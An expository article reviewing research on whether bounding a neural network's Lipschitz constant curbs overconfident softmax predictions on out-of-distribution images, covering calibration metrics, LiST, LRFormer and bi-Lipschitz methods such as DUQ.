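# Lipschitz bounds and overconfident predictions on out-of-distribution inputs

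## Confidence, unfamiliar inputs and the Lipschitz constant

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which attach a probability to each answer. That probability is often close to 1 even when the network has no basis for its answer. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network for reading handwritten digits, and it gave an average probability of 91% to whichever digit it picked. One proposed remedy is to limit the network's Lipschitz constant, which measures how fast its output can change as its input changes. Researchers disagree about whether this prevents overconfidence.

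### From logits to confidence

For each input, the network computes one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, and the logits for a photograph are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts "cat", and its confidence, meaning the largest class probability, is 0.67. The margin between cat and dog, the class with the next-highest logit, is 2 − 1 = 1. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 100 to all three would leave the probabilities unchanged.

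Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) prove in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* that multiplying all the logits by any factor above 1 keeps the predicted class and never lowers its probability. For example, logits of 6, 3 and 0 give the predicted class, "cat", a probability of 0.95. Multiplying them by 5/3 gives 10, 5 and 0, which raises that probability to 0.993.

Wei and colleagues also explain why training increases the factor. The usual training objective, cross-entropy loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Once the network classifies a training image correctly, training can reduce the loss further by making the logits larger. They tracked the average size of the logit vector in a network learning CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. It grew during training, both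 for CIFAR-10 images and for photographs of house numbers that were not used in training. In one of their examples, the network assigned a confidence of 1.0 to its prediction for an image from outside CIFAR-10.

### Unfamiliar inputs, near and far

A network is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its chance of being right. On ordinary test images this is a matter of degree. It is starker for an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one from a source other than the training distribution, because in the usual experiments such an input belongs to none of the network's classes. Every possible answer is then wrong. The best the network can do is spread its probability evenly, which for ten classes means a confidence of 0.1, the lowest that softmax allows. (A blurred photograph of a cat also comes from a shifted source, but it still has a right answer.)

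Two pairs of datasets recur in this literature. Experimenters train a network on CIFAR-10 and then test it on either SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, or CIFAR-100, which has the same format as CIFAR-10 but a hundred other classes of object. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark suite, classes CIFAR-100 as near-OOD because its images show specific objects, as CIFAR-10 images do. It classes SVHN as far-OOD, along with handwritten digits, textures and scenery, because digits and textures differ from CIFAR-10 images in both meaning and low-level statistics. The earlier *OpenOOD* (2022) defined near-OOD data as differing only in meaning, and far-OOD data as also having an obviously different visual style. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses these splits for CIFAR, and notes that for ImageNet, which has a very wide range of labels,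 the benchmark sorts datasets by how hard they are to detect.

"Near" and "far" in this sense can't be used as distances in an inequality, and they don't reliably predict how confident a network will be. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports the average confidence of a network trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10: 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.764 on the objects in CIFAR-100 and 0.800 on the house numbers in SVHN. The network was therefore slightly more confident on the far dataset than on the near one.

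### The Lipschitz constant

Treat an image as a long list of pixel values, and measure the distance between two images in the usual way, as the square root of the summed squared differences. Write f(x) for the logits that the network gives to input x. The Lipschitz constant L of the network is the smallest number for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. If L is 5, moving the input by a distance of 0.1 moves the logits by at most 0.5. The constant depends on the choice of distance, so a figure for one measure does not carry over unchanged to another.

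A global Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function's output can change, relative to its input, anywhere in its domain. A local constant sets that limit only within a small region, such as a ball around one image. The function 3x has a global constant of 3. The function x² has none, because it gets steeper without end, but between −1 and 1 its local constant is 2. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that for a smooth function with a single output, the constant on a region without dents or holes is the steepest slope anywhere in that region.

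Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the constant has to describe a classifier's scores, because the predicted label jumps at the boundary between two classes and so has no Lipschitz constant. Softmax has a constant of ½, according to Luo and colleagues, who correct a figure of 1 from earlier work. Probabilities therefore move at most half as far as the logits.

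Multiplying every logit by five also multiplies L by five. This is roughly the intuition behind *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2023), which proposes capping L to restrain confidence on OOD inputs. But L limits only how much a network stretches the distances between inputs. A network that gave every image identical logits would have an L of 0, and a small L does not prevent feature collapse, in which a network maps OOD inputs onto the same internal features as training inputs.

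The Lipschitz constant of a single linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a fixed vector, is the largest singular value of W. Subtracting the layer's outputs for two inputs x and x′ cancels the fixed vector and leaves W(x − x′). The largest singular value is the most that W can stretch any vector, and W stretches some vector by exactly that much. For example, a matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second has singular values 3 and 0.5, so its constant is 3.

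Now stack two layers, g after f. The second layer stretches a difference by at most its own constant, and the difference that reaches it is at most the first layer's constant times the original:

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ L_g · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L_g · L_f · ‖x − x′‖

The same step repeats for any number of layers, so the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. ReLU, the common operation between layers that replaces negative numbers with zero, has a constant of 1, so it doesn't change the product. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024.

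The true constant can be far lower than the product of the layers' constants, because successive layers may stretch different directions most. Suppose the first layer triples the first coordinate and halves the second, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 3, so the product bound is 9. Together the layers multiply both coordinates by 1.5, so the true constant is 1.5. Brau and colleagues call the product typically too pessimistic, for this reason among others. The product is not even finite for a transformer with standard attention layers, because those layers have no global Lipschitz constant.

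### Imposing a bound

Every ordinary feed-forward network without attention has some finite constant, but nobody chose it. There are three common ways to choose it.

The loosest method adds a penalty to the training loss. In Parseval networks, which Brau and colleagues describe as the early example, the penalty grows as WᵀW departs from the identity matrix and is zero when W is orthogonal, that is, when all its singular values equal 1. Because training must also reduce the classification loss, it moves the weights towards orthogonality but isn't guaranteed to reach it.

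Spectral normalisation directly rescales a layer's weight matrix W to keep its largest singular value at or below a chosen coefficient. The simplest version divides W by that singular value. Computing the value exactly at every training step is slow, so implementations estimate it with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by W and then by the transpose of W, rescaling it each time. The vector turns towards the direction that W stretches most, and the stretch along it approaches the largest singular value from below. Stopping early therefore gives an estimate that is too small, which leaves the layer with a larger Lipschitz constant than intended. In a twenty-layer network, raising the coefficient from 1 to 2 raises the product bound from 1 to over a million.

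A 1-Lipschitz network computes each weight matrix W from unconstrained parameters, using a formula that produces only matrices that satisfy the Lipschitz constraint. For example, one formula subtracts the transpose of a square matrix θ from θ and applies the matrix exponential. The result is orthogonal for any θ, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is exactly 1 throughout training. Brau and colleagues put spectral normalisation in the same family because it also maps free weights to constrained ones. This is mathematically fair, but the guarantee is only as good as the estimate of the largest singular value. They also describe optimisers that keep the constant at 1 by moving only among orthogonal matrices.

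### What the usual scores measure

Most papers on OOD inputs treat the network as a detector and measure how well its uncertainty score separates OOD inputs from familiar ones. The simplest such score is 1 minus the confidence, but most of these papers do not report the confidence itself.

The standard metric for OOD detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar input. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a network that gave every familiar image a confidence of 0.99 and every OOD image 0.98 would have an AUROC of 1. Many papers also report FPR95, which likewise depends only on order and is the share of OOD inputs accepted as familiar when the threshold is set to accept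 95% of familiar inputs.

AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, also measures how well a detector ranks inputs. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are targets, and recall is the share of targets that the detector flags. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on the mix of inputs and on which kind counts as the target. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their digit network against five pooled OOD sources and got an AUROC of 91%. AUPR for the same detector was 98% with OOD inputs as the target and 76% with digits as the target. Guessing would have scored 80% and 20%, so the detector's improvement over guessing was larger with digits as the target.

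Expected calibration error (ECE) does take the level of confidence into account. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. If a network answers with confidence 0.9 and is right 80% of the time, that bin's gap is 0.1. People normally measure ECE on test data from the training distribution, but Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) warn in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that calibration on such data is a weak predictor of behaviour when the inputs shift. They also warn that the score is sensitive to the choice of bins. On house numbers shown to a CIFAR-10 network, where accuracy is zero, ECE would equal the average confidence, which is easier to report directly, though few papers do.

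### Three claims about OOD inputs

A claim that a method helps with OOD inputs may mean that confidence on them is low, that it is lower than on familiar inputs, or that it does not rise when the inputs are changed slightly. People often treat these claims as the same. Hein and colleagues reported both average confidence and AUROC, and their figures show that one claim can hold without another.

| Network in Hein and colleagues | OOD input | Average confidence | AUROC |
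|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ordinary training | CIFAR-10 | 0.732 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary training | SVHN | 0.570 | 0.710 |
| CIFAR-10, extra training on noise | noise | 0.100 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, extra training on noise | perturbed noise | 0.985 | 0.032 |

The house-number network classifies CIFAR-10 images, such as frogs and trucks, as digits with an average confidence of 73%. Its confidence still separates them well from real house numbers, because its confidence on those is 98.0%. The CIFAR-100 network is less confident on its OOD inputs but separates them much less well, because its confidence on its own test images is only 75.1%. A method that lowers confidence on all inputs can therefore reduce OOD confidence without improving the separation. A network can also have a good AUROC and still be nearly certain about OOD inputs. For example, Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit network had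 an AUROC of 96% against characters from other alphabets, with an average confidence of 86% on them.

The bottom two rows concern one network. Hein and colleagues had trained it to give every class equal probability on noise images, and it does so perfectly on fresh noise. They then searched around each noise image for the change that raised confidence most, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a large allowance, but the results still look like noise. Average confidence rose from the minimum to 0.985, and the network gave higher confidence to the altered noise than to a real photograph in about 97% of random pairings. A test on fixed images would have missed this. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) lists a stricter score, worst-case AUROC, which is the lowest AUROC attainable when each OOD input may be perturbed.

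## The view that a bound on sensitivity limits confidence

People who favor limiting the Lipschitz constant L point out that cross-entropy training tends to enlarge the logits. The margin between two classes can change greatly between two inputs, however close they are, unless a limit on L keeps the change at most proportional to the distance between them. A network with a small L therefore cannot be nearly certain about an input close to one on which it is undecided.

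### How training makes a network steeper

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2022) proves that for a network choosing between two classes, L goes to infinity as the loss goes to zero. Such a network can use a single score, positive for one class and negative for the other. For the loss to approach zero, the predicted probabilities on the training images must approach 0 or 1, so the score must rise without limit on images of one class and fall without limit on images of the other. The distances between the images are fixed, so the slope of the score between images of different classes also grows without limit.

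The smallest example from Béthune and colleagues has two training inputs, −1 and 1, which belong to opposite classes. Take the score to be Wx. Any positive W classifies both inputs correctly, and L equals W. The loss is 0.31 when W is 1, 0.007 when W is 5 and 0.00005 when W is 10. It keeps falling as W grows, so no value of W minimizes it. Over the same range, the confidence at the input 0.5, halfway between the class boundary and a training input, rises from 0.62 to 0.993, while accuracy stays the same. If W cannot exceed 1, the loss is lowest at W = 1, so W and the confidence stop growing there. Béthune and colleagues prove more generally that one of the 1-Lipschitz functions always attains the lowest loss possible among them.

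In real training, the weights don't grow without limit, because the gradients shrink and 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero, but the growth is still visible. When Béthune and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network on handwritten digits, the largest singular value of its weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%.

### A ceiling on confidence

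A limit on L also limits confidence. Let x₀ be an input at which the network gives all K classes the same logit, so its confidence there is 1/K. Moving from x₀ to an input x at distance d changes the logit vector by at most L·d. The margin between two classes grows most when one logit rises and the other falls by the same amount. Each can then change by at most L·d/√2, because the squares of the two changes can sum to at most (L·d)², so the margin can grow by at most √2·L·d.

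Softmax confidence depends only on margins. Write m_j for the margin of the predicted class over another class j. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the exponential of the largest logit gives

confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−m_j)) ≤ 1 / (1 + (K − 1)·exp(−√2·L·d))

where the sum runs over the K − 1 other classes. With ten classes and L = 1, confidence is at most 0.31 at a distance of 1, 0.89 at a distance of 3 and 0.99 at a distance of 5.

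For K > 2 classes, this ceiling can be lowered. The predicted class cannot lead all the others by √2·L·d at once, because the bound limits the combined change in all the logits. The largest possible lead over every other class is √(K/(K − 1))·L·d, which requires raising one logit and lowering all the others equally. For ten classes, that is about 1.05·L·d instead of 1.41·L·d. A linear network can reach this value, so L alone implies no lower ceiling.

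| Distance from x₀ (K = 10, L = 1) | Ceiling with √2 | Lowest valid ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The ceiling on confidence depends on the Lipschitz constant L and the distance d only through their product. A network with L = 5 has the same ceiling at a distance of 1 as a network with L = 1 has at a distance of 5.

The calculation requires a point with equal logits, which a small L does not guarantee. A network that outputs 10 for "cat" and 0 for nine other classes, whatever the input, has an L of 0 and a confidence of 0.9996 everywhere. A weaker version requires only two inputs with different predictions, since any path between them crosses a boundary where the top two logits are equal and confidence is at most 0.5. At distance d from such a point, confidence is at most 1/(1 + exp(−√2·L·d)). With L = 1, this bound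 is 0.80 at a distance of 1 and 0.986 at a distance of 3.

For very small steps, softmax's Lipschitz constant of ½ gives a simpler limit. In a network with L = 1, moving an input by 0.2 changes the network's confidence by at most 0.1. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) shows that the constant of ½ holds for every p-norm, a family of distance measures that includes Euclidean distance.

The factor √2·L also appears in work on robustness. Brau and colleagues divide an input's margin by it to get a certificate, a distance within which the prediction cannot change. They stress that a certificate establishes stability, not correctness. If a network is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate guarantees only that it remains wrong nearby. The ceiling on confidence has a similar limitation, because it depends on the distance from a point where the network is undecided and doesn't take the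 training images into account.

### Loss temperature and the meaning of L = 1

A Lipschitz constant of 1 does not limit which class a network can predict for an input, although papers on 1-Lipschitz networks often treat it as a strict limit. If a network has constant L, dividing all its logits by L gives a 1-Lipschitz network that predicts the same class for every input. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with randomly assigned labels, so the constraint does not even prevent memorisation.

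The constraint limits the size of the logits, but a setting in the loss can undo this. Many implementations multiply the logits by a loss temperature τ before computing cross-entropy. Béthune and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to changing the Lipschitz constant. A 1-Lipschitz network trained with τ = 20 solves the same problem as a 20-Lipschitz network trained with τ = 1. If the same factor multiplies the logits at prediction time, the upper bound on confidence depends on τ·L·d. Readers can therefore infer little about a network's confidence from the fact that it is 1-Lipschitz unless they also know the temperature.

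The choice of τ affects what the network learns as well as how confident it is. Béthune and colleagues tested this on a toy problem in which each of two classes had 90% of its points in a large cluster and 10% in a small one. The network fitted both clusters when τ was high, but when τ was low it treated the small clusters as noise, because it could not make its score steep enough to fit them without losing more on the large ones. On CIFAR-10, tuning τ moved small networks along a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and a suitable value gave 88.2% validation accuracy. They attribute part of the poor reputation of 1-Lipschitz networks to people leaving τ at its default of 1.

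Béthune and colleagues also suggest treating the absolute score of a two-class 1-Lipschitz network as its confidence, and having the network abstain when this score is below a threshold. The absolute score is at most the distance to the class boundary, so the network abstains on inputs near the boundary. An OOD input far from the boundary may still get a high score.

### How confidence changes with the permitted constant

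Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, provide the clearest measurements of how L affects confidence. They trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with Lipschitz constants from 1 to 128, along with an unconstrained network of similar design. They report a signed expected calibration error (ECE), which is average confidence minus accuracy, so it is negative for an underconfident network and positive for an overconfident one. Adding it to the accuracy gives the average confidence.

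| Network | Accuracy (%) | Signed error (points) | Average confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1 | −23.0 | 40.1 |
| L = 4 | 78.2 | −13.5 | 64.7 |
| L = 16 | 85.5 | −3.2 | 82.3 |
| L = 32 | 86.7 | +1.5 | 88.2 |
| L = 128 | 88.6 | +5.5 | 94.1 |
| No constraint | 93.0 | +4.7 | 97.7 |

Confidence on CIFAR-10 test images falls steadily as the constraint tightens, which is good evidence that L controls a trained network's confidence. But the lowest setting, L = 1, is a poor way to fix overconfidence. That network is right 63% of the time but its confidence is only 40%, and its accuracy is 30 points lower than the ordinary network's. Chiron and colleagues explain that where the true class changes abruptly between nearby inputs, the output of a network with a small L cannot change as sharply, so the network has to spread its probability across classes.

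Their method, Lipschitz Scaling Training (LiST), looks for the constant at which confidence matches accuracy. It builds on temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the logits of a finished network by a number T, chosen to give the best probabilities on held-out data. (This temperature divides the logits, whereas τ multiplies them.) Dividing the logits by T also divides L by T. LiST uses this during training:

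1. Train for one pass through the data with the current constant L.
2. Find the best T on the held-out tenth of the training images.
3. Replace L with L/T and spread the new constant evenly over the layers.
4. Repeat until L settles, then fix it and continue training on all the images.

If L is 40 and the network is overconfident, with a best T of 1.25, the next constant is 32. If the network is underconfident, T is below 1 and the constant rises. On CIFAR-10 the process took about 2,200 passes and ended near L = 34.7. Starting values from 0.01 to 10 led to final constants within 3% of each other.

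The resulting ECE was 0.79%, against 1.60% for the best fixed constant, 32, and 4.72% for ordinary training. In a separate comparison in the same paper, LiST had an ECE of 1.27% on CIFAR-10, so its advantage over a well-chosen fixed constant may be small. On CIFAR-100 the constant settled at 25.0, with an ECE of 1.61%. The right constant also depends on the amount of data, and it fell to 5.2 with only 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

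Constraining a network during training differs from rescaling its logits afterwards. Multiplying the logits of the network with L = 1 by about 1.85 corrected its calibration best, which suggests a constant near 2. But when the constraint was imposed from the start, a constant of about 32 gave good calibration. Chiron and colleagues attribute most of the gap to accuracy. The network with L = 1 makes many more mistakes, so its probabilities should be less extreme than those of a more accurate network.

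None of these tests uses OOD inputs. Chiron and colleagues name overconfidence on such inputs as a problem with ordinary networks, but they leave OOD detection to future work. The ceiling also barely limits confidence at the constant that LiST selects. With L = 34.7 and ten classes, even the lowest valid ceiling reaches 0.99 at a distance of about 0.19 from a point with equal logits. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255 moves the image a greater distance, about 0.22. A constant small enough to force low confidence over larger distances would make the network underconfident on ordinary images.

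Krishnan, Al Makdah and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing*, found the same relation between the Lipschitz constant and confidence in a classifier that is not a neural network. They place reference points among the training data and choose class probabilities for each. Training minimises the loss while limiting how much the probabilities of linked points may differ, relative to the distance between them. This constrains the probabilities directly, not the logits. They give each test input the probabilities of the nearest reference point.

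On handwritten digits, with 5,000 reference points, both accuracy and confidence rose with the permitted Lipschitz constant. Above about 175 the constraint had no effect, because the best unconstrained solution already satisfied it. In a simpler problem, where the classes were the black and white squares of a chequered board, Krishnan and colleagues instead looked for the smallest constant that kept the loss within a given margin of its minimum. As they widened the margin towards 0.25, confidence fell smoothly towards 0.5 while accuracy stayed at 0.93. At 0.25, accuracy dropped to 0.54. Up to a point, tightening the constraint can therefore lower confidence without lowering accuracy, at least in a two-class problem in two dimensions.

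These tests also use only inputs from the training distribution. The rule for new inputs would be little help outside that distribution, because it would give a noise image the confidence of the nearest reference point, however far away that point was.

### Attention and the claim about transformers

Ye and colleagues make the claim about OOD inputs explicitly. They propose restraining the growth of a transformer's logits by limiting the Lipschitz constant of each block. They write that limiting how much the output changes when the input changes slightly can prevent overly confident predictions on OOD samples. They offer this as an explanation and do not derive an upper bound on confidence from it.

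Such an argument needs a further condition to apply to a transformer, because attention layers have no global Lipschitz constant. An image transformer cuts a picture into patches and represents each patch by a vector. An attention layer applies a linear map to the vectors and replaces each one with a weighted average of the results. To find the weights, it multiplies each original vector by one matrix to get a query and by another to get a key. It then scores each pair of patches by taking the dot product of one patch's query and the other's key, and applies softmax to the scores.

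Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that the output of a dot-product self-attention layer can change arbitrarily fast as its input changes. Suppose the inputs are three one-coordinate vectors, 0, s and −s, with s positive, and the query, key and value matrices all equal 1. The dot product of 0 with anything is 0, so the first vector gives equal weight to all three and its output is their average, 0. If the first vector moves slightly above 0, its score with s rises and its score with −s falls, so the average shifts towards s. A larger s makes the weights shift faster and increases the effect of each shift on the average. At 0, the output changes (2s² + 1)/3 times as fast as the first vector. This rate is 1 when s is 1, 67 when s is 10 and 6,667 when s is 100, and it has no upper limit because s has none.

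Kim and colleagues note that the layer's rate of change has a maximum if its inputs stay within a fixed range. Pixel values have a fixed range, so a transformer may have a finite Lipschitz constant on real images, but the constant depends on that range and can be very large.

Kim and colleagues propose scoring each pair by minus the squared distance between query and key instead. This gives attention a finite constant provided that queries and keys use the same matrix. LRFormer, the transformer designed by Ye and colleagues, also uses the negative squared distance but keeps separate matrices. It adds a scaling factor:

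score = −α · ‖query − key‖² / (‖Q‖ · ‖X‖)

Here ‖Q‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of all the queries, and ‖X‖ is the length of the longest input vector. Doubling every input vector quadruples the squared distance but also doubles both terms in the denominator, so the scores stay the same. With ordinary dot products, the scores would quadruple and the weights would become much more extreme.

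The factor α sets how sharply the weights respond to distance. At α = 0 every score would be equal, and each patch would receive a plain average of all the others. A large α concentrates the weight on the closest keys, so a small movement can shift it from one patch to another. The constant that Ye and colleagues state for the attention weights is proportional to α. They recommend the largest α that preserves accuracy. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 56% at α = 1, 66% at 100, 64% at 500 and 62% at 1,000. They report only accuracy and a loss on test images, although the same experiment could have tested whether a tighter bound lowers confidence on OOD inputs.

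### What the LRFormer experiments measured

Ye and colleagues compared four kinds of attention on CIFAR-100, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. They took the best test results reached during training, at an accuracy of about 85%. ECE was 0.066 with dot-product attention, 0.048 with the squared-distance attention of Kim and colleagues, 0.028 with cosine-similarity attention and 0.018 with LRFormer's attention. LRFormer also had the lowest negative log-likelihood (the cross-entropy loss on test images), at 0.538, compared with 0.580 for dot-product attention. Cosine-similarity attention had the highest, at 0.626, despite having the second-lowest ECE.

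The fall in ECE from 0.066 to 0.018 is large, and better classification is unlikely to explain it because all the networks had similar accuracy. Selecting the best values on the test set makes every figure somewhat optimistic. A larger problem is that both measures were taken on CIFAR-100 images with networks trained on CIFAR-100, so they only support the claim that LRFormer's attention improves calibration on familiar inputs.

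For OOD inputs, the fairest comparison gives every method the same backbone, a small six-layer transformer. The competing methods include SNGP and DUE, which combine spectral normalisation with a distance-aware output layer. The comparison measures AUROC with house numbers from SVHN as the OOD inputs.

| Method on the six-layer backbone | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
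| Ordinary transformer | 0.755 ± 0.05 | 0.783 ± 0.02 |
| SNGP | 0.828 ± 0.03 | 0.813 ± 0.01 |
| DUE | 0.835 ± 0.04 | training did not converge |
| LRFormer | 0.850 ± 0.05 | 0.842 ± 0.01 |

On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, LRFormer separates house numbers from familiar images better than the ordinary transformer does. Its lead over SNGP and DUE on CIFAR-10 is about 0.02, which is less than the reported spreads of 0.03 to 0.05. Its lead over SNGP is clearer on CIFAR-100.

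The paper's headline results look stronger but are harder to interpret, because they combine the effect of the attention layer with that of the whole architecture and its training. A larger LRFormer trained on CIFAR-10 reached an AUPR of 0.993 against SVHN, compared with 0.990 for SNGP. Ye and colleagues copied the other methods' figures from the papers that introduced them, which used other backbones. LRFormer has 19.9 million parameters, and they give 36.5 million for the SNGP family. LRFormer is also five percentage points more accurate than SNGP on CIFAR-100. Even so, it did worse than SNGP at separating CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 ones, with an AUPR of 0.777 compared with 0.801.

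Whether the models were pretrained is also unclear. Ye and colleagues state that they did not use models pretrained on extra datasets, yet they give a learning rate for pretraining, and their supplement lists settings for pretraining on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The rate the paper gives for pretraining is the one the supplement gives for later training on CIFAR, and vice versa. Pretraining could matter, because in their test on the six-layer LRFormer, starting from ImageNet weights raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.850 to 0.913, a gain about three times the size of LRFormer's lead over SNGP there.

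The paper's title and explanation concern overconfidence, but its OOD experiments measure detection. The metrics, AUROC and AUPR, depend only on how inputs are ranked, so they don't show how confident LRFormer is on SVHN's house numbers. Neither the main text nor the supplement reports any network's average confidence on SVHN or any other OOD dataset.

The closest thing to a direct test is a visual comparison by Ye and colleagues, who trained small networks on two interlocking crescents of points in a plane and coloured the plane by predictive uncertainty. They judge LRFormer's map nearly ideal, with uncertainty following distance from the training points more closely than in the other methods' maps. They credit this to a bi-Lipschitz constraint in its attention layers. However, their supplement derives only an upper bound for those layers, and an upper bound allows confidence to rise with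 distance. The supplement also describes an optional output layer based on a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its training data. They write that this layer makes the network return equal probabilities for OOD inputs, but they do not make clear which of their results used it.

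## The view that distances must be preserved in both directions

A classifier's hidden layers turn each input into a list of numbers, its features, and the output layer computes the logits from those features alone. If a house number and a frog have the same features, the network is therefore equally confident about both. This is called feature collapse, a term from *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020). Researchers who worry about collapse regard an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant as only part of a remedy. They also want features that keep different inputs apart and an output layer that becomes less certain as the features move away from those of the training data.

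### Why an upper bound allows collapse

A network with an L of 0 satisfies every upper bound but gives every input the same output. Van Amersfoort and colleagues give a less extreme example. Each input has two coordinates, both scattered around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the class depends only on the sign of the first, apart from a little label noise. The most accurate classifier ignores the second coordinate. A feature map that keeps only the first coordinate has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and it gives (1, 1000) the same features as (1, 0), although no training input is near (1, 1000).

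Whether the network should flag that input depends on what the coordinates mean. If they are medical measurements, a doctor would want to know about the 1000, but if the second coordinate is the temperature on a distant planet, the network should ignore it. The network can't learn which case applies from the training labels, and ordinary training lets it discard whatever doesn't help it classify. Van Amersfoort and colleagues accept that requiring a network to register every change in its input is in tension with accuracy, because the network must then represent irrelevant changes too.

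The proposed remedy is to make the feature map bi-Lipschitz. Writing h(x) for the features of input x, this means that

L₁ · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs, with L₁ above 0. If L₁ is 0.5 and an input lies at least 10 away from every training input, its features lie at least 5 away from the features of every training input. The upper bound still has a job, because without it two almost identical photographs could have very different features, and a large distance between features would not mean that an input was unfamiliar.

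### What the output layer has to do

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, ask what a classifier should predict if the true labels outside the training domain could be anything, including whatever would embarrass the classifier most. They prove that the best worst-case prediction is a mixture. If q is the probability that the input is familiar and there are K classes, then

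prediction = q · (the network's own prediction) + (1 − q) · (1/K for every class)

With ten classes and an original confidence of 0.9, the mixture's confidence is 0.5 when q is 0.5 and 0.18 when q is 0.1. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) concede in a longer version of the work, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, that an unfamiliar class may resemble a familiar one. For example, CIFAR-10 has a truck class, so a network trained on it could reasonably give "truck" a higher probability than other classes for a pickup truck from CIFAR-100.

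An ordinary output layer computes each logit as a dot product between the features and a fixed vector for the class. Its confidence therefore depends on how far the features are from the boundaries between classes, whether or not there are training data nearby, and it does not estimate q. This is true even when the features preserve distances exactly. In the earlier two-class example with training inputs at −1 and 1, suppose the score equals the input, so the upper and lower constants are both 1. The confidence is 0.73 at the training input 1 and practically 1 at the input 100.

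A Gaussian process, by contrast, predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs, using a similarity that decreases with distance. With the radial kernel exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2), two feature vectors h and h′ have a similarity of 1 if they coincide, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. When an input resembles no training input, the prediction returns to the prior, a score of 0 with high variance.

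Liu and colleagues call a model distance-aware if its uncertainty rises with the average squared distance from the input to the training data. Taken literally, this definition can require more uncertainty near training data than far from it. If half the training inputs are at −5 and half at 5, the average squared distance is 25 at 0, where there are no data, and 50 at 5, where half the data are. A Gaussian process behaves more usefully, because its variance is high at 0 and low at 5.

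### DUQ: centroids and a gradient penalty

Van Amersfoort and colleagues' method, Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), drops softmax. Each class c has a centroid e_c, a running average of the features of its training images, after multiplication by a matrix W_c that the network learns for that class. For an input x the network computes

K_c = exp(−‖W_c h(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

where n is the length of the centroid vector and σ sets how quickly the value falls with distance. DUQ predicts the class with the largest K_c and treats the distance to that centroid as its uncertainty. With σ = 0.1, the setting in *probly* (2026), a software library of uncertainty methods, K_c is 0.61 when the average squared difference per coordinate is 0.01, and 0.007 when it is 0.1. Softmax probabilities must sum to 1, but the K_c need not, so the network can report that an input fits none of its classes.

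To discourage collapse, DUQ adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · (‖gradient of ΣK_c with respect to x‖² − 1)²

DUQ's two-sided penalty grows when the summed output changes too quickly or too slowly with the input. A one-sided penalty, which grows only when the output changes too quickly, corresponds to an upper Lipschitz bound. On two interlocking crescents of points in a plane, DUQ with the two-sided penalty was certain only near the training points. With the one-sided penalty, its map of uncertainty was clearly worse.

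Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their own explanation of this speculative. The sum of the K_c is a single number, so its gradient at any input points in one direction, and the penalty does not constrain changes at right angles to that direction. For example, the map that keeps only the first of two coordinates has a gradient of length 1 everywhere, so it satisfies such a penalty exactly, but its output does not depend on the second coordinate.

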